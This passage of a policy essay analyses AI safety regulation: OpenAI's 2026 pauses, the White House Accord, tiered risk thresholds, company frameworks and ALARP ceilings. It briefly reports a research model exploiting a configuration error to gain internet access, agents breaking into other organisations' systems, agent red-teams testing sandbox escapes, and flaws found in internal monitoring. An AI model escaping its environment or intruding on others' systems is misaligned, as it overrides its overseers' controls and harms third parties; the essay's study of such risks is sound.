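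OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival keeps it from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer can still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Building inspectors don't accept a weak roof because the one next door is weaker. Lowering safeguards in response to a rival is defensible for misuse that the rival's model already makes just as easy, but a regulator that allowed it would also need to limit the total risk from all developers. Otherwise, a series of individually reasonable exceptions could lead to a level of risk that nobody would have approved at the start.

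### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its development twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. The company reported "great cost and delays" from the new security standards and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Public figures for the cost of safeguards are rare, but these are not enough to calculate K because OpenAI did not estimate how much the safeguards reduced the risk.

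The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October without internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the search OpenAI paid for also benefited everyone else who uses the tool.

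OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible, but the training pauses were short. In Gan's racing model, a developer's chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 32.5% if it falls two weeks behind two equal rivals. For a prize of $1 trillion, that is an expected cost of about $8 billion. Falling a year behind would halve its chance and cost more than $160 billion. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a delay of about two weeks, but no leading developer is known to have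 accepted a delay of about a year.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. A developer whose safeguards had not yet failed in public might not have paused. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the pauses improved safety. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities when they tested the company's internal monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

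OpenAI argues that restraint by single companies is not enough. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility at a staff meeting of a joint voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. A developer would ask for common rules whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or mainly wanted to avoid slowing down alone.

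### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American president. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not cover how fast the companies may develop AI.

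For audits, the accord works somewhat like a building code, because no signatory falls behind the others by paying for an auditor if they all do. But a signatory that slows down alone still loses its lead. Gan calculates that if every developer raised the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5% to 25% but remained free to choose its speed, they would race harder, raising the share for research into stronger models from 50% to 75% and leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, or to about 4% with a common rule on research as well.

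Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, but this follows almost directly from his assumption that it leaves developers free to choose their speed. In practice, an auditor might find a problem serious enough to delay a release, and the model doesn't measure how well audits work. Any delay would still depend on the company's willingness to act on the finding, since the accord doesn't penalize companies that ignore their auditors.

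A rule on speed would have to limit something inspectors can check. AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for research into stronger models. Developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so a developer that secretly used that research to improve its models would also be helping its rivals. Auditors could verify these shares more easily than a 1% chance of extinction. But fixed shares slow development most in its early stages, while most of the danger comes later.

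Gan's model suggests that publishing all research into stronger AI models would go further. If every developer shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have reason to develop at the pace the common rule sets. Real developers would probably publish late and keep some results secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

Developers may also not be able to agree on a slower pace by themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A law would avoid much of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining joint action by developers with government measures that change their incentives, and says specific proposals will follow.

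An American law would bind only developers in the United States. AI Futures Project estimates that these developers are four to eight months ahead of China's, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. For roughly that long, a national rule could let American developers add safeguards without losing their lead to domestic or foreign rivals. After that, the United States would need China to accept a similar limit, or it would face the same choice as a developer that slows down alone.

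## Proposals to tier AI thresholds by severity of harm

A limit that applied to both American and Chinese developers would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, but governments would still have to choose the limit. Building codes set a stricter target for a hospital than for a barn because a hospital's collapse would do more harm. Similarly, several groups have proposed sorting AI harms, or the models that could cause them, into tiers by severity, with a threshold or a set of safeguards for each tier.

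A JCSS target is a probability that depends on both the harm from a failure and the cost of safety. Most existing AI schemes copy the tiers of harm without copying the probability or the cost.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Someone, preferably a regulator, first sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

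Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in a million chance of success. A model that raised each group's chance to 1 in 100,000 would add 9 in 100,000 a year, just under the limit. The developer could then test how much its model helps people with similar skills, and add safeguards if it helps more than that. If a hundred groups were trying, the same model would add nine times the permitted risk. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but a capability threshold chosen without any such numbers could be far too strict or far too lax.

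Koessler and colleagues think a regulator has to settle three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how to balance false alarms against missed dangers when all the estimates are uncertain, and how to account for the cost of safety. A regulator can loosen the threshold when safety is expensive, as in P* = γK/H, or it can fix an upper limit regardless of cost and use cost only to decide how far below that limit a company must go. Koessler and colleagues describe both options without choosing between them, but they recommend a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

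The right limit also depends on which hazards and what period it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but a launch with unusually little toxic risk could now carry more risk from debris. To allow the same total risk, an AI regulator with separate limits for biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks would have to make each one stricter than a single limit for all three. A limit on harm within twelve months of release would not count harm from a weapons project that took several years.

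Risk thresholds can use the same units for every danger, so a company can see whether it is spending too much on preventing cyberattacks and too little on preventing pandemics. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model has is acceptable. However, the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that one optimistic assessor can't determine the result. Until estimates improve, they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. For example, exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the model's release.

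### Pairing risks with controls

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, try to translate an accepted probability into measurements a developer can check every week. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a key control indicator, such as how hard it would be to steal the model's files. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. A developer that can't achieve the required level of control has to pause.

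In their fictional example, a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that nobody can yet establish such links reliably. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. A test made of those tasks would give some indication of danger outside the laboratory, which an ordinary hacking score does not.

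Choosing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. Campos and colleagues expect developers mostly to adjust their models' capabilities, because few safeguards exist against the most severe harms. In the formula, K at some point becomes so large that developers can afford to meet the target only by building a less capable model.

The illustration does not explain why the tolerance is 1%. At a discount rate of 3%, 1% is the cost-optimal target for a $500 million loss if dividing the risk by e costs about $170 million. If it costs $17 million, the target is 1 in 1,000. Campos and colleagues consider cost only indirectly: they would require a developer that departs significantly from the norms of other industries to justify doing so, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

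When the harm can't be quantified, the proposal is to set a probability for a described scenario instead, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This threshold is easier to write down but harder to defend, because the scenario covers both a damaged substation and a national blackout. If the blackout would cost a thousand times more than the damaged substation, its cost-optimal target is a thousand times stricter.

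### Numbers where possible, scenarios elsewhere

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a more flexible scheme. Campos, Papadatos and Schuett all contributed to it, so its agreement with the two earlier proposals is not independent support for them. The tiers would be numerical where analysts can estimate probability and severity. In one example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm is acceptable and a 95% chance is not, while for a serious harm a 1% chance is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Assuming safety costs the same for both harms, these limits are cost-optimal only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one.

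Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks the most promising area for such numbers. Companies already report many attacks, and AI will probably exploit weak systems before it can break into strong ones, so small losses should give some warning of larger ones. For harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would describe a set of scenarios. A scenario that came fully true would mark the highest tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones. If scenarios don't work either, they would base the tiers on capabilities instead. They also want larger safety buffers at higher tiers, because placing a dangerous model one tier too low does more harm there.

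Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of attaching safeguards to the tiers. Under the first, a company may choose any combination that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, which gives it a reason to look for cheap and effective measures. Their example is a $500,000 technique that makes a model 10% less likely to give dangerous help. If risk falls in proportion, and further techniques work equally well for the same price, dividing the risk by e takes between nine and ten of them, so K is about $4.7 million. The cost-optimal target for a $1 billion loss would then be about 1 in 7,000 a year. They picked the 10% and $500,000 figures arbitrarily, but a regulator would need real figures of this kind to calculate K.

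Under the second approach, a regulator requires particular safeguards, such as strong protection against the theft of model files, whatever they cost. The memo suggests that this may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Building codes use both approaches. A designer may choose between steel and concrete, but can't leave out the fire exits, even if the building is otherwise very safe.

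A proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of harms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), Raman and others suggest thresholds for toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, and call for a safety margin. Structural targets limit the probability of a distinct event, such as a roof collapsing in a given year, so they fit these harms poorly. A biased hiring system, for example, does a little damage every day. A regulator could limit the amount of such harm per year, but a limit on the probability that it happens at all would mean little.

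### The lines that laws and companies have drawn

Laws and company policies do contain numbers, but they are nearly always sizes of harm, not probabilities.

| Law or policy | Smallest harm it covers |
|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage |
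| xAI's safety framework | More than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| OpenAI's governance framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |

Each threshold determines which harms the law or policy covers, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, which excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't specify whether a 1 in 100 chance per year is too high. A building code written this way would list the buildings whose collapse mattered without specifying how strong to make them.

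The drafters don't seem to have derived the thresholds from a common value of life either. If California's casualty and damage thresholds are meant to be equally bad, each person killed or seriously injured counts as much as $20 million of damage. The equivalent figure is $10 million for xAI and roughly $100 million for the Preparedness Framework. The thresholds may just be round numbers, which is harmless in a rule about which incidents to consider but would matter if anyone used them as values of H.

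The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a tiered target. Signatories define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that these estimates can be anything from a rating such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. A signatory can state a tolerated probability for each severity, but doesn't have to. The Code also requires a safety margin to account for improvements after testing, the limits of the tests, and users getting around safeguards.

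OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines its levels by what a model can do. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The levels follow severity only roughly, with the company associating the Critical level in biology with millions of deaths.

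The 2026 governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has three tiers. For biology and cyberattacks, the upper two are worded almost identically to High and Critical, but the smallest harm covered has fallen from thousands of deaths to just over 50. If OpenAI had derived the tiers from a tolerated probability for each size of harm, a change this large should have altered at least one tier. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability.

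### The first model to reach Critical

A threshold can require a company to act even if it doesn't specify a probability of harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had become the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the Critical level required stronger safeguards. OpenAI didn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster before it responded, and a rule that required such an estimate might not have led to any response yet.

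The case also exposed a weakness in the 2025 framework, which required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had therefore set the threshold before it knew what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite came after Astra had neared the threshold. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that revises its rules just as a model reaches a threshold has to decide what is acceptable while it has a valuable product waiting. Koessler and colleagues wanted thresholds fixed in advance to avoid this.

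In late September, OpenAI said it aspires to have safety cases for its training runs, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case could supply the missing probability if its readers agreed on how low it had to be.

### Company frameworks compared with other industries

The most detailed evidence on company practice is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

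No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Meta described specific outcomes that it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and hoped that sharing its approach would encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models. None of the twelve companies specified a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. The companies did better on organisation, where best practice would earn 75%, compared with 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that they can adopt risk committees like those in banks more easily than failure probabilities like those in engineering.

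A low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's preferred approach, since Stelling and colleagues work there and their criteria follow the framework that Campos and colleagues published. SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy, which came third. The study assesses companies' written promises, which may not match how careful they are in practice. The finding about probabilities is less open to these doubts because anyone can check the documents for a number. OpenAI's newer governance framework doesn't contain one either.

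Vague commitments may even protect a company legally. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep it below 1 in 10,000. If voluntary policies become enforceable, regulators may have to set the numbers themselves, because companies that volunteer numbers take on the most legal risk.

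Ziosi and colleagues find similar gaps in their review of the field. Some companies treat capability thresholds as a signal to stop and others as a trigger for more safeguards, and they often leave out safety margins. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions that involve high uncertainty and harms that are hard to measure. That is a fair objection to relying on a single calculated optimum, but companies still have to decide how much safety is enough, and a company that sets a capability threshold without any calculation makes that decision with less information.

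### One model in several tiers

General-purpose AI models are harder to classify than buildings because they have no single use. An engineer usually knows a building's class from its use. If an owner turns a barn into a theatre, an inspector can see the change, and the building has to meet the requirements for a theatre. But the same AI model might schedule operations for a hospital, write letters for a fraudster and help a saboteur study a power grid, and a customer can give it new tools without telling anyone. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such systems don't fit easily into one category, and that companies may exploit the definitions to avoid stricter rules.

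It makes more sense to apply the tiers to harms than to models. Each model would then have to meet a limit for every tier that its possible harms fall into. Classifying each model by the worst harm it could do would be simpler, but it would put most frontier models in the top tier, so the tiers would no longer distinguish between them.

Suppose a model could cause harms of three sizes, and each further $10 billion spent on safeguards divides all three risks by e. Protection against theft of the model's files might work this way, since a thief could use the files to cause any of the three harms. The discount rate is again 3%, and the starting probabilities are invented.

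| Harm from one failure | Yearly chance before safeguards | Target if this were the only harm | Chance when total cost is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 1 in 370 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 37,000 |

The same $10 billion reduces all three risks, so the developer should add up their expected losses and keep spending until the total falls to γK, or $300 million a year, which takes about $36 billion. If the developer considered only the $1 billion harm, it would buy no safeguards, because that risk already meets the target. A regulator that calculated each limit separately, charging the full cost of the safeguards to each tier, would allow an expected loss of $300 million a year in every tier, which adds up to three times the optimal total.

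In this example the largest harm accounts for about 90% of the expected loss, so a limit on that harm alone would give almost the right answer. But if the chance of the $10 trillion harm were only 1 in a million, the model would easily meet the limit for the top tier, while its 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion harm would still be more than three times the limit for harms of that size. A regulator therefore needs a limit for each tier as well as one for the total.

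Some safeguards work against only one kind of harm. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop a cyberattack. With such safeguards, each harm has its own K, and two harms of the same size may have different targets, just as the JCSS table gives different targets for buildings with the same consequences of failure but different costs of safety. None of the tier proposals gives the costs of safety for different kinds of AI harm.

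The tiers also have to be narrow. JCSS's middle class covers ratios from 2 to 5, so the largest loss in it is a few times the smallest. A tier that started at California's $1 billion and had no upper end would include extinction, a loss 80 million times as large at $10 million a life. With a K of $10 billion, the cost-optimal targets within that tier would range from 3 in 10 to 4 in a billion a year. Tiers that each covered a factor of ten would keep the error from using one target per tier manageable. Harms without an agreed upper limit would still be hard to place, because experts who disagree about how many people an engineered disease would kill also disagree about its tier. A regulator could limit the probability of each outcome separately, which would at least show where the experts disagree.

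Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable when the tiers are combined. Some industries let a company offset a new risk by reducing another risk by at least as much. An expected-loss budget would allow this for AI too, but offsetting a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction would mean preventing $80 billion of other harm every year. A regulator that objects to this exchange, however much other harm it prevents, should exclude existential harm from the budget and set a separate limit for it.

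### A budget for several developers

Like the 1% monthly cap, these limits would apply to each developer separately and would not cap the total risk from all developers. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of AI risk often focus on one company at a time, although society accepts the risk from all of them. Campos and colleagues also define tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI, and describe it as a budget. But their example divides the budget among one developer's capabilities, so that a developer who wants to improve coding, for instance, could give it a larger share. The example doesn't cover how several developers would share the budget.

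Building codes don't limit the total risk from all buildings. When a city adds an office block, the existing ones don't have to become stronger, even though the expected number of collapses rises. This is reasonable because the city gains new offices. A sixth AI developer might mostly take customers from the first five, and so add as much risk as each of them but much less benefit. The formula for P* doesn't account for this because it leaves out benefits. Limiting the total risk from all developers forces someone to consider whether another developer is worth the added risk.

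An equal split is the simplest, but it may waste money. Suppose two developers share a risk budget of 4 in 100,000 a year, and dividing its own risk by e costs the first $10 billion and the second $30 billion. Total spending is lowest when their shares are proportional to those costs, so the first should get 1 in 100,000 and the second 3 in 100,000. An equal split would cost about $5 billion more. But giving larger shares to developers with higher costs rewards them for exaggerating those costs. A regulator could auction the shares instead, so that a developer claiming to need more risk would have to pay for it.

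A shared budget is only as reliable as the estimates it is based on. It also doesn't cover developers in countries that haven't joined or models whose files are already public.

### An absolute ceiling with ALARP below it

Many industries use two risk levels instead of relying entirely on either an optimum or a fixed limit. Koessler and colleagues trace the approach to a 1974 British safety law. For example, Britain's nuclear limit for the death of a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and risks below 1 in a million are considered broadly acceptable. Between the two levels, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

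Suppose a regulator applied this to a $10 trillion AI harm, with an absolute ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, and treated a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeded ten times the benefit. Below the ceiling, ALARP would require the developer to reach a probability ten times lower than the cost-optimal target. If K is $10 billion, the optimum is 3 in 100,000 and ALARP requires 3 in a million, so the ceiling makes no difference. If K is $1 trillion, the optimum is 3 in 1,000 and ALARP alone would allow 3 in 10,000, so the developer has to reduce the risk further, to 1 in 10,000, or not build the system.

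An economist would object to that last step, from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, because it costs about $1.1 trillion and prevents an expected loss worth about $67 billion as a lump sum. Spent elsewhere at $10 million per life saved, the difference could prevent around 100,000 deaths. A ceiling changes the result only when safety is so expensive that even ALARP would permit a higher risk, and in those cases it requires spending that the cost-benefit calculation does not justify.

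Defenders of ceilings can reply that the calculation is least trustworthy in those cases. If the true loss were $1,000 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $6.7 trillion, and the ceiling would have prevented a serious mistake. A ceiling also protects people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits. Because the ceiling doesn't depend on K, a developer can't loosen it by claiming that safety is expensive, and may have to abandon the project if it can't meet it.

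These are strong reasons to have a ceiling, but they don't determine where to set it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should consider benefits when they define a threshold, even if nobody may appeal to benefits when applying it. The ceiling is then absolute only for the developer, since the regulator has already weighed the gains and losses to society. A regulator could choose the ceiling by testing several candidates against a wide range of values for H and K and picking one that avoids very bad results across most of that range. Ziosi and colleagues list a method of this kind, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, but add that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

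The lower level would need more changes than the upper one. A 1 in a million yearly chance of death is small for one person, but the same chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion a year. If spending another $10 billion would divide that risk by e, it would prevent a loss worth about $1.7 trillion as a lump sum. A regulator that copied the nuclear figure and told developers they could stop there would forgo the most cost-effective spending in the scheme. For existential harm, it would be safer to have no lower level, so that developers always have to consider cheap improvements.

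Koessler and colleagues report that critics of ALARP find it vague, overly cautious and stifling to innovation. Vagueness is the most serious problem for AI, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about what is practicable. A developer could argue that a month's delay is grossly disproportionate because it would lose its lead, although most of that loss would be a rival's gain. The regulator would have to specify that only costs to society count, and how many times larger than the benefit they must be to count as grossly disproportionate. Once both are specified, ALARP becomes the cost-optimal calculation with a larger value of H, and the developer and regulator still need to estimate the harm, its probability and the cost of safety.
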